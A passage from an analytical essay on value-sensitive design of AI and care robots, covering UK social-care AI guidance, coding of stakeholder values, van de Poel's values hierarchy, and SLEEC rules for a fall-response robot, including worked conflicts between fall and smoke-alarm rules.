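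A second document, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), followed on 20 November, issued jointly with the health department. It is non-statutory, so it creates no legal duties of its own, and it is mainly for local authorities. Ministers presented it as a way to reduce paperwork. News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026) reports their figures from a pilot in Swindon, where an AI tool cut the time for writing up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. Less typing is a clear gain, but the shorter conversation is harder to judge. That is when a person can tell the council what matters to her, and the figures don't show whether people said less.

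*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) draws on interviews with suppliers, care bodies and councils for a government-funded project meant to inform any further guidance.

The collaboration meanwhile continued as the AI Alliance in Care, which its leaders planned to present at a second Oxford summit in March 2026. In their slides, Thorn and Casson, in *Oxford project on responsible use of AI in social care*, describe it as a community of good practice that keeps the 2025 definition, offers practical tools and presses for changes in regulation. By July it was producing governance recommendations for technology companies and care providers, according to Emmer De Albuquerque Green (2026), in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*

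### Reading a policy text for values

A designer can read a policy document in four passes. First, she marks the values it names or implicitly protects. Second, she separates duties from aspirations. Third, she notes who owes what to whom under each duty. Fourth, she lists what the document leaves open.

Separating duties from aspirations takes the most care. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* defines "must" as a requirement and distinguishes mandatory from advisory wording. Texts about care are looser. SSSC, which regulates the care workforce in Scotland, tells workers in its *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) to "get consent from the people you support when using AI in their care". This is worded as an order, although the title calls it a principle. In such cases the designer has to ask what would happen to someone who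 didn't comply. A "must" in non-statutory guidance binds people only if a law, a contract or an employer's rule backs it. The annex of relevant laws, principles and guidance in the Scottish Government's *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026) is a useful place to start looking for that backing.

In one clause of their statement, the care workers expect employers "to take on full responsibility for any harm that may be caused using AI", provided that staff followed procedures and policies correctly. The clause doesn't name a value, but fairness to staff is a reasonable guess, since the care workers say elsewhere that they don't want to bear responsibility for AI alone. They word the clause as a duty, but they can't impose it, so it remains a demand until an employer accepts it. The employer would owe this duty to the care worker. The resident, who is most likely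 to be hurt, isn't a party to it, and neither is the company that made the system.

The gaps in the employment clause matter a good deal after a fall. Suppose the home's procedure tells staff to wait while the robot speaks to the resident. The clause protects a carer who waits, even if the resident gets worse. If she hears the thud and runs in, she has broken the procedure and might lose that protection, although many people would call what she did good care. The designer can therefore require that the procedure allow staff to go in on their own judgement, and that the robot log whom it alerted and when, because otherwise nobody can show who followed the procedure. The log will also record that the resident fell and what she said about it, which raises a privacy question.

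The home's promise is shorter and leaves more open to interpretation. Its value terms are choice and wellbeing, but not safety, so a designer who writes "safety" beside "wellbeing" is already interpreting the promise. The Oxford white paper points to a wellbeing principle in the Care Act 2014, so she should check what the law counts as wellbeing before she reduces it to physical health.

"We promise" sounds stronger than "we hope", but nobody could tell from the sentence alone whether the home had kept its promise on a particular evening. The provider owes that promise to every resident. The carer acts for the provider, so her wish to know at once is relevant as a way of keeping the promise, but it gives her no claim of her own. If she spends an hour on the floor persuading one resident to accept help, it could matter that the others were promised the same.

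The word "both" in the promise leaves many questions open, such as whether choice includes refusing help, whether a wish the resident expressed calmly in advance counts for more than what she says on the floor, and who judges her wellbeing and after how many minutes. Peter Zein, who advises Kent Council from his own experience of care, raised another that designers easily miss when he spoke at the Oxford launch. "AI is okay if you can talk or use your fingers," he said, in Rivers's account. If the robot accepts only spoken answers, the home is offering choice only to residents who can speak. The designer should take these questions to the manager and the residents, because if she answers them herself, the home will have a policy it never adopted.

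### Whether to start from policy

The best argument for starting from policy is that some of it is binding. Data protection, equality and human rights law apply whatever workshop participants prefer, which is partly why engineers who write machine-checkable rules draw on law. But the texts that use the most value words tend to have the least legal force. Providers follow the Oxford guidance voluntarily, and the November guidance is non-statutory. A designer who wants legal force has to trace each duty to the law behind it, and some duties may have no such law.

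Policy also has a legitimacy that one designer's interviews lack. More than 70 organisations and people worked on the Oxford definition, including some who receive care, though that doesn't settle how far they can speak for others. This legitimacy covers only the words they agreed on, so a designer who decides that the resident's refusal lapses after ninety seconds can't claim that the collaboration endorses that time limit.

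A more modest advantage of policy lists is that they can cover topics interviews miss. A resident talking about falls is unlikely to bring up bias or sustainable technology, both of which are among the eleven areas. A policy can also protect residents who cannot take part in an interview. However, the six values in the definition do not include safety or privacy. Privacy is among the eleven areas, and the word "including" leaves room for more values, but the carer who needs to know about every fall would have to raise her concern under wellbeing. Policy lists and interviews are equally good for finding gaps in each other.

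Critics usually complain that policy is vague. Dirk Lukkien, a researcher at a Dutch centre for long-term care, notes that high-level guidelines for responsible AI have multiplied while few studies specify what those guidelines require in settings such as nursing for older people. Defenders can answer that the vagueness is deliberate, since a national text that fixed how long a robot should wait would be wrong for many homes. That answer is fair as long as somebody settles such details locally, because otherwise homes are left with the supplier's default setting.

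Agreed wording is also easy to misuse. Emmer De Albuquerque Green warns of "care-washing", in which a company's products sound concerned with wellbeing, dignity and autonomy but serve the company. A company could sign up to "ethical innovation", one of the headings in the suppliers' pledge, and change very little. The Oxford collaborators reduced this risk by publishing the working groups' separate texts, so designers can read what each group wrote as well as the joint wording. For example, the care workers' demand about liability is far more specific than "accountability", another of the pledge's headings.

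The remaining objection is that policy documents are written at a distance from the people they affect, and I don't think better drafting would fix that. Nobody at Oxford had met the woman on the floor. The care workers know many people like her, but their statement is mainly about what they need as employees, and it doesn't say what to do when a resident refuses help. It seems best to take the limits from law and policy and the content from the people in the home. The provider's promise is enough to rule out a robot that never asks the resident anything, but the designer can't learn from it whom the woman meant by "anyone".

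## Value models: from coded statements to norms and design requirements

The designer of the fall robot now has a folder containing what the resident and the carer said, the provider's promise, perhaps some interviews with other residents, and a few notes on what staff have seen people do. An engineer can't build from this folder, and people can't easily argue with it, because the same word may mean different things on different pages. So the designer makes a value model, an explicit structure that lists the relevant values, defines each for this setting, and records who holds them and how they relate to one another.

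It is easy to leave out of a value model who holds each value and how the values relate. *Ethical framework of assistive devices*, a 2017 review, cites a study in which relatives and carers of older people worried more about safety than about privacy or independence. A model that listed only "safety" and "privacy" would not show that the people asking for a monitor are often not the people being monitored. Relations matter because one value may be a means to another. A resident may want privacy for its own sake, or because staff treat her as frail once they have seen her on the floor. In the second case, a designer could perhaps help her in a way that doesn't involve privacy.

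### From a transcript line to a value

Researchers usually identify values in what people say by thematic coding. They attach a short label, called a code, to each relevant piece of a transcript, merge codes with similar meanings, group the remaining codes into themes, and decide which values the coded passages express.

In their Swiss nursing-home study, Zhong and Schmiedel coded single words, phrases and whole sentences. They merged a code for getting to the therapy room without accidents with one for ensuring safety by guiding the resident there, creating a code about protecting the resident from danger on the way. Similar mergers reduced 315 initial codes to 104. They then grouped the merged code with one about adapting to a person's way of walking, under the theme "Robot in Motion". If a participant had picked a value card, the researchers assigned that value to the code; otherwise they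 inferred the value from what the participant had said. The mergers make the material manageable, but the combined code no longer distinguishes a person who wants to arrive unhurt from one who wants to be shown the way.

In deductive coding, the researcher starts with a list of defined values and looks for each one in the text. In inductive coding, she codes the text first and names the values at the end. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) applied inductive coding to published papers instead of interviews. Two reviewers copied out relevant passages, coded them and looked for themes separately, then compared their themes and named them as values. They took the names from existing literature, so a list of values influenced even this study, though only at a late stage. Most projects mix the two approaches in some similar way. Deductive coding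 is easier to check but misses any value that isn't on the list. Inductive coding can pick up those values, but the researcher then has to find names for them.

Coders can disagree about a perfectly clear sentence. One of the Swiss residents said, "The robot should not simply enter the room without permission." The researchers read this as a concern about physical privacy and about control over her own space. Suppose another coder is struck by the word "simply":

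| Step | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Robot needs consent to come in | Robot should behave like a polite visitor |
| Theme | Access to the resident's room | Manners |
| Value | Privacy | Courtesy |

Both readings fit the definitions on the study's cards, where privacy means a protected personal living environment and courtesy means friendly treatment of others. But they lead to different robots. A robot designed for courtesy knocks, says why it has come, and enters unless somebody objects, while one designed for privacy waits in the corridor until the resident says yes. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on an ordinary morning, but if the resident is lying unconscious behind the door, only the robot designed for courtesy will find her.

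In the Swiss study, a second team member independently assigned values to all 315 initial codes, and the team discussed the cases where the two coders differed. This catches careless coding but can't settle what the resident meant, because both coders are guessing from the same sentence. Somebody should ask her whether the robot may come in if she doesn't answer, and until then the value model should include both readings. Language models can also do this kind of coding, but the same ambiguity remains.

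### Lists, general theories and care practices

The simplest value model is a flat list. Abbo and colleagues built theirs from 43 publications on social robots, 24 of them about healthcare, and had two focus groups of technology ethicists review it before turning it into a web tool for robot designers. In the first version of the list, each value comes with topics marked as positive or negative. Under autonomy, the positive topic is independence, and the negative ones are emotional attachment to the robot and physical dependency on it. These topics are more useful to a designer than the word "autonomy" alone because they show that one feature can both support and undermine the same value. For example, a robot that reminds a man to drink may let him manage without his daughter's help but make him dependent on the robot. The list doesn't record who holds each value or what to do when two values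 conflict. Abbo and colleagues add that almost all their material comes from North America and Western Europe.

Zhong and Schmiedel group most of their 22 values under five: safety, autonomy, privacy, care and trust. They placed competence, collaboration, responsibility and perceived control under trust, partly because people tended to mention them together. The grouping is a convenient summary, but values that people mention together don't necessarily support one another. It also separates two wishes that conflict in the fall case and that a designer would want to see side by side. The staff's wish to hear at once about anything irregular appears as perceived control, under trust, while a resident's wish to control who comes into her room appears under privacy.

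A general theory of values already specifies how values relate to each other. Schwartz, whose ten values the Dutch card deck used, sees values as beliefs, closely tied to emotion, that motivate people towards desirable goals and hold across situations. His later version has 19 values in four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. He arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite values tend to conflict. Self-direction belongs to openness to change, and security belongs to conservation, on the opposite side of the circle, so a designer who used the theory would expect conflict between the resident and the carer before interviewing either.

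The warning is helpful, but it concerns what motivates people in general. Whether their requests are incompatible depends on the building, the staff and the machine, which the circle leaves out. Abbo and colleagues doubt that such a framework captures everything that comes up between people and robots. I think a designer who starts with the circle may also mistake a disagreement about who gets the alert for a clash of deep motives.

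The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe's care-centred framework, as Zhong and Schmiedel summarise it, has five components: the context, the care practice, the people involved, the type of robot, and the way care values appear in that practice. She takes three of the values from the political theorist Joan Tronto. Carers show attentiveness by noticing a need, responsibility by taking it on, and competence by meeting it well. She replaces Tronto's fourth value, responsiveness, with reciprocity, which draws attention to the two-way relationship between carer and care receiver. She ascribes reciprocity to the person receiving care.

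Applied to a fall, the framework raises questions that a list containing autonomy and safety would miss. A carer who hears a thud and goes in is attentive. If the sensor detects the fall instead, she may lose the habit of listening, which the home will need when the sensor fails. If the robot questions the resident, the carer who will lift her doesn't hear her answer and learns nothing from her tone of voice. However, autonomy isn't among the framework's four values. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper ranked it above safety, privacy and three other values in their framework for robot companions in people's own homes. Later focus groups with older people and carers in several countries supported this ranking except where safety was at risk, as it is in a fall.

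### The values hierarchy

Unlike these structures, van de Poel's values hierarchy ends in something an engineer can test, because it runs from values through norms to design requirements. He puts a step called conceptualisation before specification. It means defining or analysing a value to make its meaning clear, more or less independently of where it will be applied.

He uses privacy to show how much depends on this step. If privacy means secrecy, an e-health app should collect as little personal data as it can, store it anonymously where possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs an interface where users can decide who gets which data and change their minds, and a database that records their decisions. Privacy can also mean contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only where the setting makes it appropriate, for instance to a doctor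 but not to an employer. Somebody then has to establish the appropriate flows beforehand and build them into the app.

*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018), a report on one of van de Poel's lectures, proposes adding conceptualisation to the diagram as a fourth level. This seems right to me, because two teams can agree on the word "privacy" and on a three-level diagram, yet find out only from the finished product that they meant different things by the word. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, likewise complain that people often overlook how different conceptions of a value lead to different requirements.

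Van de Poel's worked example is about housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and its norms include enough living space and the provision of laying nests. The norm about space becomes a requirement of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area. Each level of the hierarchy is "for the sake of" the one above it, so the builder provides the floor area for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of welfare. A designer can therefore also start at the bottom, with an existing machine, and ask what each feature is for. If nobody can answer, the feature may be there out of habit, or for the sake of something that nobody has admitted to, such as cost.

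The figure of 450 square centimetres couldn't be deduced from the level above, so somebody had to choose it, using facts about hens and a judgement about how much space is enough. A specification typically adds who must do something, to whom, when, by what means and to what degree. It's worth writing down the reason for each addition beside the requirement.

The additions are also specific to a setting. A system that follows IoF2020's farming guidance shows the available options and also sets out their pros and cons, which suits a farmer at a screen. But a woman on the floor with a sore hip would probably not feel more autonomous if the system read her a comparison of her options.

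The adequacy of a specification can be tested in both directions of the hierarchy. Going up, each requirement should serve a norm and each norm a value, in this setting and not just in general. Going down, a system that meets every requirement should thereby respect the value well enough. The hen example passes the first test but, I think, fails the second. Its 450 square centimetres is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and it's hard to believe that a hen with that much floor is faring well, however precise the figure. Several specifications may pass both tests, and then the hierarchy gives no way to choose between them.

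Someone at the lecture asked whether a person who cares about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that what to design is a moral question, but said his approach doesn't cover it. The same limitation applies in care, where even a careful hierarchy for a fall robot doesn't cover whether the home should have hired another night carer.

### Two hierarchies for the woman on the floor

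Autonomy has more than one conception as well. Zhong and Schmiedel distinguish negative autonomy, which is deciding without even well-meant interference from others, from positive autonomy, which is making an informed decision with other people's support. A designer could defend either in the fall case. The table lists a norm and some requirements for each conception of autonomy and of safety. The times are invented, like the rest of the case.

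| Level | Autonomy as non-interference | Autonomy as supported decision | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Nobody hears of the fall against her expressed wish | She decides with the information and help she needs | Nobody lies injured without help |
| First requirement | The robot asks once, within 20 seconds | The robot says who could come and what they would do | The robot alerts the carer if she gives no answer within 60 seconds |
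| Second requirement | After a refusal it sends nothing, and asks again only if she speaks to it | After a refusal it asks again at 5 and 15 minutes | The robot alerts the carer if she reports pain or a blow to the head |

The two machines have different requirements. The first has to recognise a yes or a no reliably, even from someone who can't speak clearly, and needs little else. Its designer must consider that a woman may say no because she is dazed. The second has to hold a conversation, and it needs information about who is on duty and perhaps about the resident's health. Its designer must also consider whether asking three times amounts to pressure.

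The resident's sentence, "ask me before you call anyone", is consistent with both columns. The designer could ask her whether, if she said no, she would want the system to ask again. If she says it should leave her alone, the designer has a good reason to choose the first column. If she says she would probably panic and refuse, and would like a second chance, asking again would carry out her own plan.

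The safety column makes conflicts between the norms easier to find. If she refuses help and feels fine, the simple machine does not break the safety norm by sending nothing, provided that she really is uninjured. If she refuses and says that her hip hurts, the machine must send nothing under one requirement and alert the carer under another. The conversational machine might tell her that a painful hip can be a broken one and ask again, which could change her mind and end the conflict. If she still refuses, the home must already have decided which norm takes priority. The earlier safety norm, that staff should learn of every fall at once, would have caused a conflict every time she refused.

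According to Van de Poel, people who disagree about a value may be disagreeing about whether it is relevant to the design, how important it is, what it means, or how to specify it for the task. He suggested in the lecture that a hierarchy can show which of these is the source of the disagreement. The carer in the fall case is unlikely to think that choice is irrelevant. She may believe that it matters less than a possible fracture, that a frightened person's first "no" isn't yet a decision, or that "anyone" doesn't include her. A clearer norm would resolve the last of these, but rewording the requirements would not resolve a disagreement about importance.

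### A hundred dollars each

Welzijn.AI is a Dutch voice chatbot that asks older people about their mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain and mood, turns the answers into scores from 1 to 5, and analyses their speech for signs of declining wellbeing. *Welzijn.AI* (van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit, 2025) describes a session in which four people worked from values to requirements. A representative of an association for informal carers and a robotics student stood in for two family carers, a geriatrics specialist for professional carers, and a computer scientist for the developers.

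The participants first wrote short scenarios and then ranked them by the hundred-dollar method, in which each person divides 100 imaginary dollars among the options. The professional carer's scenario won with 130 dollars. In it, Ms A lives alone on the second floor and checks in with her robot after her walk. One day she is very late because she sat at the foot of the stairs for an hour and didn't dare to climb them. The robot asks what happened, and after two or three hours it sends a warning to a contact. The published totals for the three scenarios add up to 290 dollars, although four people should have spent 400, so they are best read as a rough ranking.

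From this scenario the group extracted four core values: autonomy, privacy, living independently, and consent or voluntary use. Safety isn't among them, which is odd because the scenario involves a frightened woman and an alarm. The group then wrote 18 requirements for the technology, its surroundings and its users, and each person spent money on them. Everyone put some money on safe data storage, a gradual flow of conversation, a help desk and practice sessions. The developer spent nothing on an on-off button, a robust portable design or agreements about who may see the data, although each of these received money from carers. Only the professional carer paid for an automatic shutdown when several people are in the room.

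The most useful result is that the person who might build the system gave no priority to letting the user switch it off, which an average over the four people would have hidden. The method forces people to choose, which a discussion often doesn't. It is less clear what the dollars measure, because someone may leave the button out if she doesn't care about it or if she assumes that any device will have one. Four people also can't represent developers or carers in general, and turning such sums into numerical weights for a machine would raise further problems.

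The group also wrote no norms to connect values to requirements. The researchers link the button to autonomy, consent and privacy, and this link passes the "for the sake of" test. But no norm specifies who may press the button, and if a worried son can switch the monitoring back on, it may serve him more than his mother. The researchers found no clear connection between the core values and another requirement, a promotional campaign.

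No older people took part in the co-creation session. In a separate session, 20 nursing-home residents, on average 83 years old, looked at a static version of the interface and ranked seven social characteristics for the chatbot. They ranked empathy first and a distinctive personality second, whereas the co-creation list included limited human-likeness. They ranked transparency sixth. Privacy wasn't one of the seven options, so the ranking doesn't show whether they cared about it.

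### Tracing features back to values

Cruz-Martínez, Wentzel and colleagues (2021) worked up the hierarchy, from design features to values, in *Toward the Value Sensitive Design of eHealth Technologies to Support Self-management*. Three researchers independently judged whether each of 70 features of ten existing technologies for people with heart and vascular disease might serve each of 11 patient values. They rated all 770 pairs as yes, maybe or no. The values came from ten interviews and a follow-up survey with 710 respondents, and each had a written definition.

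All three agreed on 65 per cent of the pairs, but 457 of those 502 agreements were on "no" and only 41 were on a clear "yes". Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum. The three were experienced researchers who had tried out their definitions on another app beforehand. It is evidently hard to judge from a description whether a feature serves a value, even with the value's definition at hand.

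The team then asked the technologies' developers, and received answers about six of the ten. They also counted a connection if two of the coders agreed on it and a developer's answer supported it, which brought the total to 98. Developers know their products best but have reasons to think well of them, so the 41 unanimous ratings are the safer figure. The researchers call all the connections hypothetical until patients confirm them.

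All ten technologies had a feature connected with a healthy lifestyle, but only two had one connected with autonomy. Only one feature, a set of motivational text messages adapted to the patients' culture, served the wish to be seen as a person rather than a patient. These counts depend on how each value is defined. Cruz-Martínez and colleagues defined autonomy as feeling in control of one's life, while the Swiss card defined it as the ability to make independent decisions. An app that lets people choose the colour of their reminders could give them a feeling of control without improving that ability.

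Engineers who want a formal procedure can follow IEEE 7000, a 2021 process standard from the engineers' association IEEE. A team using it first explores the system's context and stakeholders. It then looks for affected values by considering the harms and benefits to people, the effects on their character, the duties at stake, and the local culture. The team groups the effects by value, ranks the groups, and writes "ethical value requirements". It then turns these into system requirements by analysing the risks.

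Those requirements can be organisational as well as technical. For the fall robot, one might be that a carer on the night shift can always reach the room within three minutes, which programming can't ensure. Value-based engineering, the working method built on the standard, also includes the principle that an organisation should be prepared to give up an investment if it can't resolve the ethical problems. This partly addresses the question about battery cages. A company that follows the standard can show from its records how it arrived at each requirement, but those records don't show whether residents would recognise their values in the result.

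### The camera in the bathroom

Designers often hope to escape a value conflict by inventing something, which Van de Poel calls innovation. He distinguishes it from respecification, where the designer finds another adequate specification of the same values that doesn't produce the conflict. The Korean team behind the bathroom-camera dilemma tried innovation. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes Dori, the teddy bear robot they built for frail people living at home. In the dilemma, Mr A has nearly fallen twice, so he leaves the bathroom door open and lets the robot monitor him, but he doesn't want it to do so while he undresses. The team asked 22 caregivers and 25 nurses and other medical staff whether the robot should stop monitoring him then.

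The participants answered on seven-point scales. When asked whether the robot should obey at once if an older person tells it to stop filming, the medical staff averaged 5.28 and the caregivers 3.82, where 7 meant that it should stop immediately. The caregivers' average was close to the midpoint of 4, so they were more divided or undecided than opposed. They also saw observation by the robot more as treatment than as an injury to dignity (6.05, against 4.88 for the medical staff). Yet both groups thought that fall detection mattered more than dignity or privacy (averages of 6.41 and 5.48), and both leaned towards letting older people or their guardians change the settings. In van de Poel's terms, they shared much of the ranking and differed mainly over a specification, which was how the robot should respond when asked to stop.

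I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the differences. Four of the six questions gave p-values between 0.018 and 0.047, and none of these would remain significant after a standard correction for asking six questions. One question opened with the leading phrase "Since the care robot is not a person". More importantly, the researchers asked no older people and assumed that older people's goals would match those of their families.

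Their pose-sensing software finds 33 points on the body, such as shoulders, hips and knees, in each camera frame, and the robot uses 17 of them to work out how the person is moving. Dori can be set to record only events, such as a fall or a dose of medicine, without keeping images. The team showed that the software could follow a sudden fall in a sequence of pictures, but had not yet tried the robot in anyone's home.

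Whether this removes the conflict depends on what Mr A minds. If he worries that his daughter or a hacker might see pictures of him naked, a robot that keeps no pictures meets his norm and still detects the fall, provided the setting is on and works as described. If he minds being watched while he undresses, the conflict remains, because the camera still points at him. Van de Poel mentions a similar reaction to Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, which people felt intruded on their privacy even when it wasn't recording.

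Pose sensing also doesn't settle how the robot should respond to a refusal. If the user says "Turn off the camera", Dori explains why monitoring is needed and asks for confirmation, then stops if he says no again. When the robot is carrying out a task for a caregiver, it may ask up to three times. That number came from a second dilemma, about a man who refuses his lunchtime medicine, where both groups opposed giving up at once and many favoured three attempts. Asking three times seems reasonable for a tablet, but is harder to defend when a man is standing undressed in his bathroom. Kim and colleagues based the robot's ethical settings on the caregivers' judgements because the robot takes over part of the caregivers' role. The settings therefore follow the caregivers, who were less inclined to stop, on the question that had divided the groups.

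The opposite preference is also reasonable. *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home*, from Eindhoven University of Technology, includes the argument that it is better to be filmed naked in the bath than to fall and lie unconscious unnoticed. A designer has no conflict to resolve for someone who thinks this, and that person could reasonably ask for the full camera if its pictures would help a nurse judge an injury.

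A designer can check any proposed solution by asking whether it complies with each person's norm, in that person's own terms. If Mr A objects to the lens, a pressure-sensitive floor would do better than pose sensing, though it would still report on him. In a related technique from value sensitive design, called value dams and flows, designers include features that nearly everyone wants (flows) and avoid those that some stakeholders strongly oppose (dams). A few residents' strong objections could make a bathroom camera a dam, even if most of the staff favoured it. Probably nobody would strongly oppose a grab rail and a non-slip mat, which lower the risk of a fall without observing anyone, but they won't call for help if Mr A does fall.

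## Values written as rules a machine can check

A designer can write the requirements for the fall robot as formal rules, which software can check for contradictions before anyone builds the robot. Research groups in Britain, Canada and Italy do this for care robots with SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 so that lawyers, philosophers and people who know the setting could write the rules in something close to ordinary English.

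### From a principle to a rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages and illustrates them with ALMI, a prototype home robot with an arm and a mobile base. ALMI helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and it calls emergency support if it finds them on the floor or a smoke detector goes off.

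In the first stage, the team lists what the robot can perceive and do. Some items are events, which happen at an instant, such as a smoke alarm or a phone call. Others are measures, which the robot can look up when it needs them, such as whether the user is busy. The team looks for capabilities that raise ethical questions, such as a camera, which raises questions about privacy. It also looks for capabilities the robot needs to behave well. For example, a robot that can notice that someone is unwell also needs a way to tell somebody.

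The second stage turns principles into rules. Stakeholders choose the principles that matter for this robot and find a proxy for each, which is something the robot can detect or do that stands in for the principle. For autonomy, the proxy is assent. The robot listens for it with voice recognition, and the result is a measure called humanAssents, which is either true or false. The stakeholders then write rules of the form "when trigger then response unless condition". Calinescu and colleagues print three of ALMI's:

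| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal rule | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied, then RemindLater |
| Alarm rule | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| Fall rule | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents, then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

The third stage checks the rules against one another. In the fourth, engineers build the rules into the robot through training data that mark which situations comply and guardrails that block or require actions while the robot runs. The fifth stage verifies that the design obeys the rules. The team can return to an earlier stage whenever something fails, and should abandon the robot if the team can't complete every stage.

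Choosing a proxy, like any specification, adds content that the principle didn't have. Assent after a fall, for example, records a yes at one moment but leaves out any plan the person made beforehand, such as "ask me before you call anyone", and whether they understood the question.

### How the order of "unless" clauses settles priority

SLEEC researchers call an exception introduced by "unless" a defeater, because it defeats the rule's normal response. In a nursing home example from Townsend's team, a robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless she is undressed. In that case it doesn't open them and tells her why, unless she is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

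Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this into logic. If a means that she asks, d that she is dressed and h that she is highly distressed, the rule becomes three conditions (∧ is "and", ¬ is "not"):

- a ∧ d → open the curtains
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → don't open them, and explain
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → open the curtains

When the resident is both undressed and distressed, the later exception takes priority and the robot opens the curtains. If the two exceptions were in the reverse order, the robot would keep the curtains shut. The order therefore reflects a judgement that relieving her distress matters more than protecting her privacy while she is undressed, and a resident who disagrees would want it reversed.

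The word "unless" also means less than most people assume. "The robot opens the curtains unless she is undressed" requires the robot to open them when she is dressed. Strictly, it doesn't forbid opening them when she is undressed, and a speaker could add "and then it depends how upset she is" without contradiction. Troquard and colleagues therefore treat "in which case" as a separate instruction. If ALMI's fall rule had stopped at "unless the user does not assent", the robot would have had no duty to call and no ban on calling. The rule also bans calling in that case, which gives the user's refusal some force.

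A rule with several exceptions is also ambiguous in a way that could affect someone's health. Troquard and colleagues nest each exception inside the one before it, so the robot considers distress only if the user is undressed. In the alternative, which they mention in a footnote, the last exception that holds applies whether or not the earlier ones do. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) use this second reading in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. The two readings give the same result for the curtains, since the robot opens them for a dressed and distressed user either way.

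*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) includes a mealtime rule for patients with diabetes that can be read in two ways. If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds her, unless she is asleep, in which case it gently wakes her, unless she is in REM sleep, in which case it lets her sleep and informs the nurse, unless she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case it alerts the nurse. If she is awake, not ready to eat and at risk, the robot alerts the nurse under the reading where the last true exception applies. De Sanctis and colleagues use the nested reading, where each exception is checked only if the one before it is true, so the robot only reminds her to eat. Someone who read the rule aloud to a nurse would probably not notice the difference.

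### A fall and a smoke alarm

ALMI's alarm rule and fall rule each look reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and doesn't assent to a call. The fall rule forbids calling until minute 4. If a smoke alarm then sounds at minute a, the alarm rule requires a call by minute a + 2. The robot can obey both rules only if a + 2 is greater than 4, so it must break one if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes.

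This calculation uses the four-minute ban in the printed table of rules. In discussing the conflict, Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes, which would reduce the impossible period to the first minute after the fall. They suggest cutting the ban to one minute:

| Smoke alarm sounds | Robot must call by | Time left to call, 4-minute ban | Time left to call, 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
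| 0:30 after the fall | 2:30 | none | 1:00 to 2:30 |
| 1:30 after the fall | 3:30 | none | 1:30 to 3:30 |
| 3:00 after the fall | 5:00 | 4:00 to 5:00 | 3:00 to 5:00 |
| 1:30 before the fall | 0:30 | none after the fall | none after the fall |

When the alarm follows the fall, the one-minute ban always leaves at least a minute for the call. Calinescu and colleagues don't discuss the situation in the last row, where the alarm comes first, though someone hurrying away from smoke may well fall. If she falls and refuses help a minute or more into the robot's two minutes, before it has called, even the one-minute ban outlasts the deadline. The robot could avoid this by calling as soon as the alarm sounded, but the alarm rule lets it wait.

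The shorter ban also weakens a person's refusal on evenings without a fire. The rules used to forbid the robot from making the call for four minutes after a refusal, and now they forbid it for only one. The change was made to remove a contradiction, but the user might have preferred another solution.

An exception for fire, which seems the obvious one, would cover only a fire that was already burning at the moment of the fall. Feng and colleagues define the language so that a condition is checked when the trigger occurs, so "unless there is a fire" would miss a fire that started a minute after the fall. When they describe how to build the robot, Calinescu and colleagues have the guardrail for the fall rule give way to a smoke alarm. Most people would probably want this priority, but it doesn't appear in the printed rules.

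### A person who cannot say yes

The original fall rule forbids the robot to call when humanAssents is false, which it is both when a person refuses and when they are unconscious and can't answer. Calinescu and colleagues report this as over-restrictiveness, since the rule prevents something the robot is there to do. They write that the robot could never call for an unresponsive person. On a strict reading, though, the ban ends after four minutes and the robot may then call, but no rule requires it to.

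The revised rule shortens the ban to one minute and applies it only if the user doesn't assent and a new measure shows that she is responsive. The ban no longer applies to an unconscious user, so the robot has to call within four minutes. The robot needs a new capability to check for responsiveness. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to look for a response.

The revision fixes the most dangerous fault, but the proxy would still fail for other people. A woman who answers "Where am I?" is responsive and hasn't assented, so the robot would treat her confusion as a refusal. It would make the same mistake with a man who turns his head but can't form words after a stroke. A deaf resident who didn't hear the question might count as unresponsive, and the robot would call even though she would have told it not to. The team could add a measure for each case, but each would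 need a sensor or model that can also be wrong. It would probably help more to let the answer be yes, no or unclear, and to decide separately what the robot does when it is unclear.

### What the checking software looks for

Two tools check SLEEC rules. SLEEC-TK translates them into a process algebra, a notation for describing sequences of events in time, and compares the rules in pairs. It finds conflicts, where no robot could always obey both rules, and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. LEGOS-SLEEC turns the whole set into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any timed sequence of events satisfies it. This can reveal conflicts among three rules that comparing pairs can miss.

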